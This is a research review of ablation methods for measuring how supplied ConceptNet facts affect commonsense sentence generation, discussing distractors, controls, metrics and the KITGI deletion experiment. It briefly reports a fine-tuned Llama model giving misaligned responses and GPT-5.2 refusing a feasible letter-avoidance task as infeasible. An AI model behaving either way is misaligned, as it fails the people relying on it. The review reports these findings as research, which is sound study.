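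In all these tasks, a system classifies something or picks out a piece of text. The input sentence often already contains the information the system needs, as when a medical record names a disease. Three words from CommonGen leave far more of the scene unspecified, so relevant facts could matter more there. We can't determine that from Fu and colleagues' experiments, but they do show why a generation experiment needs a condition with random relations.

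### Replacements with effects of their own

A random fact is a good substitute only if it does no harm, and irrelevant text often does. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 benchmarks covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They added either no distractor, a random document, a random chat history or a look-alike, which is a passage written to resemble relevant material without helping to answer the question.

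| Model | No distractor | Random document | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 48.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 6.3 |

These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down. The smallest model's fall to 11.6 is mostly due to one tool-use test, where its score dropped from 10.2 to 1.7. Even so, random documents lowered the average of every model, by 9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 15% for gpt-oss-120b. The look-alikes usually lowered scores more. On the retrieval benchmark MultihopRAG, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84 with no distractor, 81 with a random document and 33 with a look-alike.

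In an ablation, replacing a useful passage with a random one could therefore lower the score both by removing information and by adding a distraction. A three-word relation is probably much less distracting than a document. Irrelevant text can also raise scores. *MUDDLE* (2026), which tests topical and random distractors separately, cites earlier evidence that some off-topic documents help. Running both deletion and random replacement is the simplest way to detect either problem.

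False facts have a far larger effect. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short contexts. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one context would give the correct figure, another would truthfully give the figure for 2016, and the third would falsely give the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. The false context differs from the correct one only in the answer it states, so the two have the same format and nearly the same length.

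Wang and colleagues gave the questions to six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions that each model answered correctly with no context, the false fact alone made the models switch to the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases, and the true fact about the wrong year, place or entity did so in 29.3%. When they added the correct fact as well, the rates fell to 21.0% and 0.9%. The false fact misled the models more often when it came before the correct one (38.1% of cases) than when it came after (3.9%).

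These results also show that deleting a fact and replacing it with a falsehood can have very different effects. The models got over 99% of these questions right with the correct fact and all of them right without it, so deleting the fact would have almost no effect. Replacing it with a falsehood would make three quarters of the answers wrong. Deletion measures how much the model needs the fact, while a false replacement measures how readily it follows its input, even when the input is false. A researcher who used only false replacements could wrongly conclude that a model needs to be given facts it already knows.

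### The off-distribution objection

Any of these operations can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on. The output may then get worse because the input is strange, even if the removed knowledge was useless.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this problem can be with images. The classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When a random 90% of each picture's pixels were replaced with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the original model's unfamiliarity with damaged pictures.

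Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, the change to the input clearly caused the change in the prediction. But people expect the result to reflect what the model learned from data, and on unfamiliar inputs it also reflects the model's random initial weights. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the only word with a mask token shows how the model responds to a token that was absent from that training, and the "importance" of every word depends on this arbitrary response.

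This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the size of the problem depends on the model.

Leaving out a relation could disrupt a T5 model fine-tuned on inputs in one fixed format, simply because the format has changed. That change should have little effect on a large general-purpose model, which has been trained on many kinds of prompts.

### Replies to the objection

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of each picture by estimated importance, replace the top fraction in both the training and test sets, and train new models from scratch, five times for each setting. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the top-ranked pixels were more informative than random ones. In a check with artificial data, only 4 of 16 features carried information, and they deliberately ranked those four last. Accuracy fell quickly as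 they removed the useless features without retraining, but with retraining it held until they had removed 75% of the features, leaving only the four informative ones.

ROAR still tests a different model from the one under study, and the pattern of gaps can itself carry information about the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on the mutual information between the modified input and the label, which is how much one reveals about the other. Gaps chosen using the labels could therefore reveal the correct label, the same risk as in Chan and colleagues' test with the top-scoring 10% of nodes.

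Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on inputs with gaps. They add a second copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with gaps. It also changed how important the removed words appeared. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the most influential words that a random search could find lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points, but that of a model trained with gaps by only 31.6. The first figure was probably inflated because the ordinary model had not been trained on inputs with gaps. A generator that takes ConceptNet relations as input could easily be trained the same way, by dropping a random number of relations from each training input.

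Another reply is to fill the gap with something natural. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average the model's output over all the values the missing part could have, given the rest:

*F*(*x_S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*],

where *x_S* is the part of the input that remains. In practice, a second language model proposes the replacements. For "bike HasA ___", however, it would quite likely propose wheels and put the removed fact back. The method measures only what the rest of the input doesn't already imply.

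Natural replacements also did badly when Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa. Mask tokens and attention masking preserved accuracy best. Deleting words was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking with RoBERTa on film reviews, and replacing word vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens with BERT. Averaging over natural replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The researchers treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the inputs are, but plausible new words can also mislead a classifier by changing the meaning, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason natural replacements scored poorly.

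*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) states that mask tokens introduce no off-distribution artefacts. Hase and colleagues' results don't support so strong a claim. Mask tokens did better than most alternatives, but training the model on inputs with gaps still made a large difference.

The easiest remedy is to correct the model's output without changing the model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that removing parts of the input can push predictions in one direction. For instance, a classifier that recognised a brain tumour switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan. They fit a simple linear correction that makes predictions on incomplete inputs match those on intact ones. It reduced the bias on medical images, tables and multiple-choice questions, including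 with Llama-3.1-8B after they replaced words with a meaningless string.

This correction would be hard to apply to free text because it needs a parameter for every pair of possible outputs, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Matching the intact predictions could also hide some of the effect of losing a fact, which an ablation is meant to measure.

### Who chooses what to remove

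In KITGI, people chose the relations to remove. A person can recognise that "two wheels" matters to a sentence about cycling, but someone who has already read the model's sentence may pick the relations that resemble it, which biases the test towards their guess. Choosing the relations before generating the output, or having a second person choose without seeing it, reduces this risk.

Removing relations at random avoids this bias, but most of the relations removed will not matter, so the average effect may be small even when one relation is crucial.

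Researchers can use a score to pick out influential elements automatically, but circularity is hardest to avoid with this approach. Many scores are computed by removing elements and recording the change, so testing them by removal partly repeats the original measurement. Hase and colleagues compared methods for finding the words that best preserve a prediction on their own, with a limit of about 1,000 passes through the network. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. This search had an advantage because it optimised the same quantity that the test measured.

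With a generator, the winning set may also have been selected because of a lucky sample, so the researcher should measure its effect on new runs.

### Controls

The most important control removes the same number of elements at random from the same input. *TAME* (2026) illustrates its value with training data instead of inputs. A Llama model fine-tuned on flawed answers gave misaligned responses 8.6% of the time. Masking a random 40% of the training tokens only lowered the rate to 8.0%, but masking the 40% with the highest scores lowered it to 0.4%. Both runs masked the same number of tokens, so the difference must come from which tokens were masked.

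With few elements, random removal can hit the relevant ones by accident. Suppose 3 of the 15 relations for bike, music and ride are relevant, and the control removes 3 at random. The chance of missing all the relevant ones is

C(12, 3) / C(15, 3) = 220 / 455 ≈ 48%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. More than half the draws therefore remove at least one relevant relation, which makes the control look more harmful and the contrast smaller. Repeating the draw several times per item gives a steadier average. Removing 3 of the 12 irrelevant relations gives a cleaner comparison, though it relies on someone's judgement of which ones are irrelevant.

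It isn't always enough to show that removing chosen items has a larger effect than removing random ones. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features inside language models that detect grammatical errors. Switching off their candidate features made ungrammatical sentences more probable, and did so more than switching off an equal number of random features, for 6 to 13 of the 13 kinds of error, depending on the model. They also required that correct sentences stay stable and that incorrect ones change more, but at most two kinds of error in any model passed all three tests. A similar check for supplied facts would be whether removing a relation about bikes leaves sentences that don't depend on it unchanged.

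Rewording a relation without changing its meaning shows how much the wording itself affects the output. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". Swapping the network's internal representations of the two endings changed whether it resolved "he" to Paul or George. Swapping the representations of synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", had no significant effect. In the bike example, "a pair of wheels" could replace "two wheels".

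Restoring the removed elements tests the effect in the other direction. Putting them all back under greedy decoding should reproduce the original sentence, so this mainly checks that nothing else has changed. Adding them to an otherwise empty input is more informative, because it shows whether they are enough to produce the sentence on their own. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a version of this test on models that process images and text, on the expectation that the response will recover quickly if the scores have identified the right elements.

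Removing elements in stages can reveal redundancy. *Tracing the Evidence* ranks elements by score and removes them in up to 20 steps, while *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* compares removing the most influential first with removing the least influential first. Hooker and colleagues found that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last of them is removed. The bike input has both "Synonym bicycle" and "HasA two wheels", so deleting either one might change nothing even if the output depends on having one of them.

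## Measuring commonsense accuracy and concept coverage

Every comparison so far depends on a score for each output. For a CommonGen sentence, the most important scores measure whether it describes something plausible and whether it contains the required words. Removing knowledge can lower one score and raise the other, so both need exact definitions.

### Definitions

Suppose sentence *i* contains *hᵢ* of its *kᵢ* required concepts. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if raters judge the sentence plausible and 0 if they don't.

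| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Fractional coverage | average of *hᵢ* / *kᵢ* |
| All-or-nothing coverage | share of sentences with *hᵢ* = *kᵢ* |
| Commonsense accuracy | share of sentences with *aᵢ* = 1 |
| Joint success | share of sentences with *hᵢ* = *kᵢ* and *aᵢ* = 1 |

A program reduces each word of the sentence to its dictionary form so that it can recognise inflected forms. The program ignores meaning, so it counts "watch" as used in a sentence about a wristwatch even if the other concepts suggest the verb. The CommonGen leaderboard run by the USC INK Lab therefore also checks parts of speech. A 2023 version of GPT-4 used all the concepts in 97.4% of examples, but used them all as the right part of speech in only 91.8%.

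Papers use "coverage" for both the fraction of the given concepts that a model includes and the share of its sentences that include them all. Lin and colleagues report the fraction. The leaderboard counts only complete sentences, as do Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*. Sakai and colleagues define coverage as the fraction but at one point interpret it as the share of complete sentences. The two measures can differ widely. Given number, wear, shirt and run, the largest Llama model in their study wrote about a number on the back of a runner's shirt but left out "wear". That sentence scores 75% by the first definition and 0 by the second. T5-Large has a fractional coverage of 95.3% on the CommonGen test set, where every item has four or five concepts. Its share of complete sentences could be anything from about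 76%, if each faulty sentence lacks one concept, to 95%, if a few sentences lack them all.

Plausibility can be judged yes or no, or graded on a scale. A scale can separate slightly odd sentences from impossible ones, but it can also measure qualities other than plausibility. In *Where and How as Key Factors for Knowledge-Enhanced Constrained Commonsense Generation*, Martínez-Murillo, Moreda and Lloret (2025) score a sentence 2 if it is grammatical and plausible, 1 if it is plausible but could be clearer or more grammatical, and 0 if it is implausible, ungrammatical or fails to convey its meaning. A change in grammar alone can therefore change the score and be mistaken for a change in commonsense.

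Sentences that are both complete and plausible have to be counted individually. If 80% of sentences are complete and 80% are plausible, the share that are both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Multiplying the two averages gives 64%, which is right only if the two kinds of failure are independent. The leaderboard's overall score is a similar product of coverage, correct parts of speech and a preference rating. It probably also penalises a missing word twice, since an absent word can't be the right part of speech.

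### Sentences that pass one test and fail the other

A GPT-3 model tested in *Learning to Predict Concept Ordering for Common Sense Generation* (Zhang, Bollegala and Peng, 2023) generated the first sentence in the table. T5-Base generated the second, a model that was not trained on CommonGen generated the third, and GPT-2 generated the last.

| Required concepts | Output | Complete | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
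| dog, throw, frisbee, catch | A dog is throwing a frisbee and catching it. | yes | no |
| body, raft, water | body of water on a raft | yes | no |
| dog, horse, ride, run, shoot | As the rodeo rider rode his horse at full speed, he expertly steered it | no | yes |
| give, lay, massage, table | A man gives a massage to a table. | no | no |

A system can do well on concept coverage and badly on commonsense accuracy. ConstLeven, a model designed to satisfy word constraints, reached a fractional coverage of 94.5%, almost the same as T5-Large. Lin and colleagues had five graduate students rank the sentences of six models on 100 concept sets that every model had covered. ConstLeven's sentence ranked first 3.2% of the time, while T5's ranked first 26.8% of the time.

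If an ablation removes the facts connecting "shoot" to the other words, the model may leave "shoot" out. The sentence is then easier to write and more likely to be plausible, so commonsense accuracy could rise even though useful knowledge was removed. Counting only the sentences that are both plausible and include every required word would show the loss.

### Why a required word goes missing

A model may omit a word because it couldn't find a scene that the word fits into, or because it didn't follow the instruction closely. Supplying facts helps directly only with the first problem.

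Sakai and colleagues tested six wordings of the CommonGen instruction on 36 models. Average coverage ranged from 77.1% to 85.8% depending on the wording. Asking for the words "in the specified order" raised coverage for most models, even when word order was ignored in measuring coverage. The phrase raised Gemma2-2B's coverage by 10.8 points, although it contains no facts about the concepts and makes the task harder.

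Training on example sentences has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B on CommonGen's training sentences, and its all-or-nothing coverage rose from 86.7% to 95.6%. A model of that size had surely learned about dogs and frisbees already, so it probably learned from fine-tuning what kind of sentence the task requires.

However, some omissions seem to come from the difficulty of the scene. In Sakai and colleagues' tests, average coverage was 91% for sets of four nouns but 37% for sets of four verbs, under the same instructions. Coverage of the verb sets varied widely between models. A model that omits a verb may still know what each action involves but fail to combine them.

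Implausible sentences are ambiguous in the same way. In *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted commonsense questions by how many new pieces of knowledge a model had to derive on the shortest correct path to the answer. Llama 3.1 answered 84.1% of the easiest third of CommonsenseQA correctly and 59.3% of the hardest third. They attribute the gap to reasoning hidden in the questions. I think missing knowledge could partly explain it, since a model is more likely to lack a fact it needs when a question requires more of them.

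Automatic checks can also misclassify a failure. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a test in which models must avoid a certain letter. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, 443 were refusals in which the model explained that the task was infeasible and used the letter in the explanation. A coverage checker could also pass a refusal that repeats all the required words. Reading a sample of the failures in each condition takes little time and would catch these errors.

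To separate the two causes in an ablation, a researcher could run it with and without a stronger instruction to use every word. If the stronger instruction restores coverage without the facts, the model didn't need those facts to include the words. Deleting fifteen relations also makes the three required words a larger part of the input, which might make a small model more likely to use them.

### What overlap metrics compare

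Human ratings are slow, so many papers score a sentence by how closely it resembles references, which are sentences that people wrote for the same concepts. BLEU-4 calculates the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the references, combines the four shares and penalises short outputs. CIDEr also compares word sequences, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset. SPICE parses each sentence into objects, attributes and relations and measures how many match.

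The sentence "a dog throws a frisbee and a man catches it" describes something absurd, but it shares nine of its ten words with the reference "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee", which a person wrote for the same concepts, shares only four of its eight words with that reference. BLEU's matching of longer word sequences and SPICE's matching of relations penalise the swapped roles somewhat, and several references per item help the human sentence score higher. But none of these metrics tests plausibility directly.

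These metrics can still rank systems well. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, the rank correlation with human preferences (weighted by coverage) was 0.94 for SPICE, 0.91 for CIDEr and 0.78 for BLEU-4. The evaluation covered six different models, some of them far apart in quality. An ablation compares the same model with and without the knowledge in its input, and many of the output sentences will be the same or nearly the same in both conditions.

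Overlap scores also depend on how closely a model's style matches the references. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that prompted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models scored below BART-Large, a much smaller model that had learned the references' style through fine-tuning. But when GPT-4-turbo compared GPT-3.5's sentences with human ones for the USC leaderboard, GPT-3.5 won or tied about half the time. Fine-tuning on the references' style can even lower a judge's rating of the sentences. After training on CommonGen's own sentences, Qwen-2.5-7B won or tied in 32.5% of comparisons with human references, down from 42.9%.

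A null result on these metrics is therefore hard to interpret. In an early draft of the CommonGen paper, Lin and colleagues added retrieved commonsense sentences to the models' inputs and saw only "very marginal improvement". The added sentences may have had little effect on the outputs, or they may have had an effect that the metrics didn't detect.

### One experiment scored by metrics and by hand

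Martínez-Murillo, Moreda and Lloret, who also built KITGI, ran an experiment that shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. They used BART and T5, each in a base and a large version, and a prompt that asked for a short sentence, listed the words and added ConceptNet relations for each one. The test items were 992 concept sets from CommonGen's development set, whose references are public. They compared four conditions:

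- No external knowledge: the researchers fine-tune the model on CommonGen and generate without relations.
- Knowledge in inference: the model gets relations when it generates but has no fine-tuning on the task.
- Knowledge in training: the fine-tuning inputs contain relations and the test inputs don't.
- Knowledge in both: relations are present throughout.

The table gives the CIDEr scores. It omits T5 given knowledge only during training, because the paper reports the same scores for T5-Base and T5-Large on all seven metrics in that condition, presumably by mistake.

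| Condition | BART-Base | BART-Large | T5-Base | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No external knowledge | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| Knowledge in inference | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| Knowledge in training | 0.142 | 0.136 | – | – |
| Knowledge in both | 0.151 | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.169 |

The low scores for knowledge in inference reveal little about the facts. Without fine-tuning, the models often copied the prompt or wrote something unrelated.

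The training-only condition is the closest to an input ablation. If it uses the same fine-tuned weights as the last condition, as the description suggests, the difference between the two conditions is the effect of removing all the relations at inference. CIDEr falls by 0.009 for BART-Base and 0.010 for BART-Large. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues attribute this drop to the missing context. But the BART models that never had relations scored 0.150 and 0.148, higher than the models that had them only in training. If the missing facts caused the drop, the models that never had relations should have scored lower too. A more likely cause is that the other models were fine-tuned on prompts with relations, so prompts without them were unfamiliar input.

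Knowledge appears to make almost no difference between the first condition and the last. T5-Large gains 0.001 on CIDEr and 0.007 on both BLEU-4 and HHEM, a hallucination detector, but loses 0.015 on AlignScore, which measures factual consistency.

The researchers then rated T5-Large's sentences by hand on their three-point scale. They also tried refined retrieval, which takes up to 20 relations for each of six types suited to everyday scenes, such as AtLocation and HasProperty. Simple retrieval takes the first five relations that ConceptNet returns for a word.

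| Rating | No knowledge | Simple retrieval | Refined retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, correct | 775 | 878 | 918 |
| 1, regular | 49 | 25 | 12 |
| 0, incorrect | 168 | 89 | 62 |

(The paper's table has 88 incorrect sentences for simple retrieval, but its text has 89, which is the number that makes the column add up to 992.)

The share of correct sentences rises from 78.1% to 88.5% with simple retrieval and to 92.5% with refined retrieval, gains of 10.4 and 14.4 percentage points. The paper reports gains of 13% and 19%, which are relative to the 775 sentences that were originally correct. If every sentence rated 1 or 2 is counted as plausible, the gains shrink to 8.0 and 10.7 points, because some of the improvement was in grammar or clarity.

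Simple knowledge improved 116 sentences and made 12 correct ones incorrect. The standard error of the net gain is about 1.1 points, so the choice of test items can't explain the gain. Refined knowledge improved 178 sentences and made 31 correct ones incorrect. The refined prompts could contain many more relations as well as better chosen ones, so the extra 40 correct sentences may be partly due to the number of relations.

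Some of the changes are easy to connect with particular relations. T5-Large wrote about a machine wearing something when it had no added knowledge, and about a person wearing something when it did. Added knowledge also seemed to introduce errors. Given a relation that places a shirt on the upper body, the model put a shirt on someone's head. For "watch", simple retrieval returned only relations about the timepiece, and the sentence misused the verb. These explanations are untested, since nobody removed the shirt relation to see whether the model would still make the same mistake.

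Averaging explains much of why CIDEr did not reflect the gain of 10 points. If the net gain of 104 sentences had raised the CIDEr of each by a fifth, the average over all 992 would have risen by only 0.0035, a third of the drop from removing BART-Large's relations. Correcting one or two words could easily raise a sentence's score by less than a fifth, and a plausible new scene that differs from the references could lower it. Alternatively, the ratings may exaggerate the gain.

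### Rater agreement and raters who know the condition

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues don't report how many people rated the sentences, how well the raters agreed, or whether they knew which condition each sentence came from. They also give no coverage score, so some of the newly correct sentences might have become plausible by dropping a word.

Honest mistakes make an effect look smaller. If a rater gives the wrong yes-or-no answer with probability *e*, whatever the sentence, then

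measured effect = (1 − 2*e*) × true effect.

If a rater misjudges 10% of sentences, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 8. Knowing the condition is a worse problem, because a rater who expects the knowledge to help may pass doubtful sentences when the model had it and fail them when it didn't. This bias can produce an effect where none exists, and adding items doesn't reduce it. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gain here, since that would take about a hundred biased decisions and the differences between sentences such as those about the machine are obvious. It could explain some of the gain, particularly for sentences on the border between "regular" and "correct".

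Mixing the outputs from all conditions, hiding their sources and having at least two people rate each output helps protect the ratings from bias. When two conditions produce the same sentence, it needs only one rating, which applies to both.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most sentences are good. Two raters who each say "plausible" 90% of the time at random will agree on 82% of sentences. Kappa corrects for this:

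κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. Lin and colleagues report a high rank correlation of 0.85 among their five students, but it concerns the ranking of outputs from different models. It doesn't show that two people would give the same yes-or-no answer about a single sentence.

### Language models as judges

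A language model can rate thousands of sentences without being told which condition each came from. Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between a model's sentence and a human reference, shown in shuffled order, and its choices matched human choices 81.6% of the time. If all the disagreements were random mistakes by GPT-4o, then by the formula above, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as about 6.

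Some of a judge's errors are systematic. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked a model which of two sets of CommonGen sentences was more diverse. It picked the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They then had GPT-4o score each set from 1 to 5, averaged the scores over five runs and chose the set with the higher mean. These choices matched human choices 80.6% of the time. A model judging plausibility could have the same position bias. If an ablation always showed the full condition second, that bias alone could produce a large effect.

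Model judges also tend to favour longer texts and the output of their own model family. The length bias is a particular risk in an ablation because supplied facts can make sentences longer. Zhang and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to prefer concise sentences, but this may only reverse the bias.

The choice of judge affects the scores more than the ranking of systems. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) tests whether generated articles satisfy given constraints. Its results were almost the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, while GPT-5 Nano was stricter but ranked the systems similarly. An ablation should therefore use the same judge for every condition, and its accuracy figures should not be compared with those from another judge.

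Preferring one sentence to another is also different from judging commonsense accuracy, because the judge may choose on style when the model's sentence and the human one are both plausible. Human writers would score a win-or-tie rate of roughly 50% against each other, so a model's score of 50% doesn't mean that half its sentences are nonsense.

### Current scores, ceilings and floors

The table gives results from a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, with coverage scored as all-or-nothing. CommonSyn is a set of about 83,000 training sentences that they generated with a language model.

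| Model | Coverage (%) | Wins or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 95.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.0 | 43.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86.7 | 31.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B, fine-tuned on CommonSyn | 97.9 | 53.6 |

Larger models score near the maximum on coverage. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model reached a fractional coverage of 98.9% when Sakai and colleagues asked for the words in a set order. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords 98% of the time when that was its only instruction. Human-written sentences score 99.0% on the leaderboard. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current ones presumably rarely miss a word.

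A ceiling like this limits what an ablation can detect. Ai2's *CommonGen-Lite*, a small version of the benchmark for testing language models, has 400 examples. A model that succeeds on 98% of them without any supplied knowledge fails on eight. If supplied facts fix half of those failures, the score rises by one point, or four sentences. But if the facts had no effect, four changed sentences would still all improve or all get worse by chance one time in eight. The researcher would probably report no effect, although the knowledge had halved the failures.

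T5-Large had much more room to improve, with 217 of its 992 sentences rated below correct before it received any relations. This makes the relations' effect easier to detect, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much they would help a model that would have written most of those sentences correctly without them.

The opposite problem is a floor effect. Without task training, BART and T5 copied their prompts, so the choice of relations could not have made much difference to their scores, and removing the relations could not have lowered those scores much.

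Harder items make a ceiling effect less likely. A researcher could use sets of five concepts or sets with several verbs, chosen before seeing any outputs so that the selection doesn't favour sentences that happened to turn out badly. Researchers could also use graded ratings, or the change in the log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed sentence, to detect when a sentence gets worse but stays plausible.

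## The KITGI experiment: removing relevant ConceptNet relations

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues built KITGI from concept sets that T5-Large had failed without ConceptNet relations and passed with them. In October 2025, they reported that when they deleted the relations that seemed most useful and generated the sentences again, the share that were both plausible and complete fell from 91% to 6%. They concluded that relevant knowledge is critical for coherence and concept coverage. The deletion, or something that changed along with it, clearly caused this drop, but it is less clear that the loss of useful facts was the reason.

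### Building the dataset

The researchers began with the 993 concept sets in CommonGen's development set. T5-Large generated two sentences for each, one from the concepts alone and one from the concepts followed by up to five ConceptNet relations per concept. The researchers labelled a sentence 1 if it was correct and plausible and 0 if it wasn't. KITGI consists of the 121 concept sets (12%) that were labelled 0 without relations and 1 with them. It excludes the other 872, including any for which the relations made the sentence worse.

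Martínez-Murillo and colleagues don't mention fine-tuning T5-Large on CommonGen for the KITGI experiment, but they probably used a fine-tuned model from their companion study, where they trained for four epochs on 90% of CommonGen's training data. In that study, which used almost the same concept sets, T5 models without this training often copied the prompt. None of the sentences printed from KITGI look like copies of the prompt.

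The 121 inputs contain 1,635 relations, an average of 13.5 each. Each input has three to five concepts, so five relations per concept would have given a higher average, but ConceptNet didn't return five usable relations for every word.

### Choosing 659 relations to remove

The researchers read the relations for each item and deleted those they judged most helpful for writing a sentence. They give no other criterion. They removed 659 relations (40%) and kept 976, which lowered the average from 13.5 to 8.1 per item.

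The KITGI paper reports the share of each relation type before and after filtering. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives a rough count of the deleted relations.

| Relation type | Share before | Share after | Deleted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelatedTo | 40.4% | 31.6% | 352 of 661 (53%) |
| AtLocation | 13.0% | 16.2% | 54 of 213 (26%) |
| Synonym | 8.0% | 11.2% | 22 of 131 (16%) |

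They deleted more than half of the RelatedTo relations, and infer that people find this type particularly important for writing a sentence. This is a little surprising because RelatedTo is ConceptNet's vaguest type, but it may help by clarifying which meaning of a word to use. For example, (watch, RelatedTo, look) doesn't describe a scene, but it indicates that "watch" is meant in the sense of looking.

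### Look, watch and window

That relation comes from the item they explain in most detail. All fifteen of the item's relations are of type RelatedTo, and the table shows which ones they say they removed.

| Concept | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| look | see, seeing | glance, eyes, view |
| watch | look | time, wrist, clock (listed twice, once misspelt) |
| window | looking | glass, opening, house, wall |

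The researchers removed "see" and "seeing" because they are close to the intended meaning of "look". For "watch", they removed only the link to "look", since most of the word's relations concern timepieces, which are irrelevant to this scene. They kept the rest as background knowledge about the objects.

With the filtered relations, T5-Large generated "A man is looking at a window." The sentence is plausible but leaves out "watch". Martínez-Murillo and colleagues explain that the model could not combine "watch" with the other words because the supplied knowledge described a wristwatch.

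However, the full input contained the same timepiece relations, and the researchers had rated the sentence it produced as plausible. For "watch", the only change was the loss of the one relation that pointed to the verb. The model may have needed the fact that watching is a kind of looking. Or it might have used the verb correctly without that fact if the input had not also described a clock. Only the first explanation supports the claim that the model needed the deleted knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show which is correct. Deleting "see", "seeing" and "looking" didn't stop the model from using "look" and "window".

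### The results

They rated each sentence on whether it made sense and whether it contained every concept. The first table gives the results with all the relations included.

| Full condition | Implausible | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept missing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All concepts present | 0 | 111 | 111 |
| Total | 0 | 121 | 121 |

The second gives the results after they removed the 659 relations.

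| Filtered condition | Implausible | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept missing | 54 | 34 | 88 |
| All concepts present | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Total | 79 | 42 | 121 |

The number of plausible sentences fell from 121 to 42, and the number of complete sentences fell from 111 to 33. The number that were both plausible and complete fell from 111 to 8, or from 91.7% to 6.6% (91% and 6% in the paper).

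Rating both criteria was a good decision, because 34 of the 42 sentences that were plausible after the filtering (about a third of the total) lacked a required word. The plausible sentences contained every concept less often (8 of 42, or 19%) than the implausible ones (25 of 79, or 32%). The model may have made some sentences sensible by leaving out an awkward word, as it did with "watch". But the evidence for a trade-off is weak. If plausibility and completeness were unrelated, we would expect 11 or 12 sentences with both instead of 8, and the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points.

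### What the filtered sentences look like

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues describe three patterns in the filtered sentences, two kinds of failure and one kind of success. They don't count how many sentences fit each pattern.

In cases of **misleading knowledge**, the relations for a word concern the wrong meaning, and the model tends to leave the word out. Besides "watch", another example is the input "fall, ground, jump", where the relations for "fall" were about autumn and the model generated "A man is jumping on the ground."

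**Unhelpful knowledge** consists of relations that have the right meaning but don't connect the concepts. Given attempt, fence, knife, stick and throw, the model generated "Someone throws a knife and attempts to throw it into the fence," which leaves out "stick." The researchers consider the relations for each word relevant, including one that describes a stick as a small piece of wood. But "stick" is more likely to be a verb here, as in trying to make a thrown knife stick in a fence, so this looks like another case of misleading knowledge.

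Sometimes weak relations seem to be enough. Given boat, sail and day, the model generated "Boats sail on a sunny day." The remaining relations included that boats travel on water and that day is the opposite of night. The researchers suggest that the contrast with night helped produce "sunny day", which seems doubtful because "sunny day" is a very common phrase. They could easily have tested this by deleting the relation between day and night, but they didn't.

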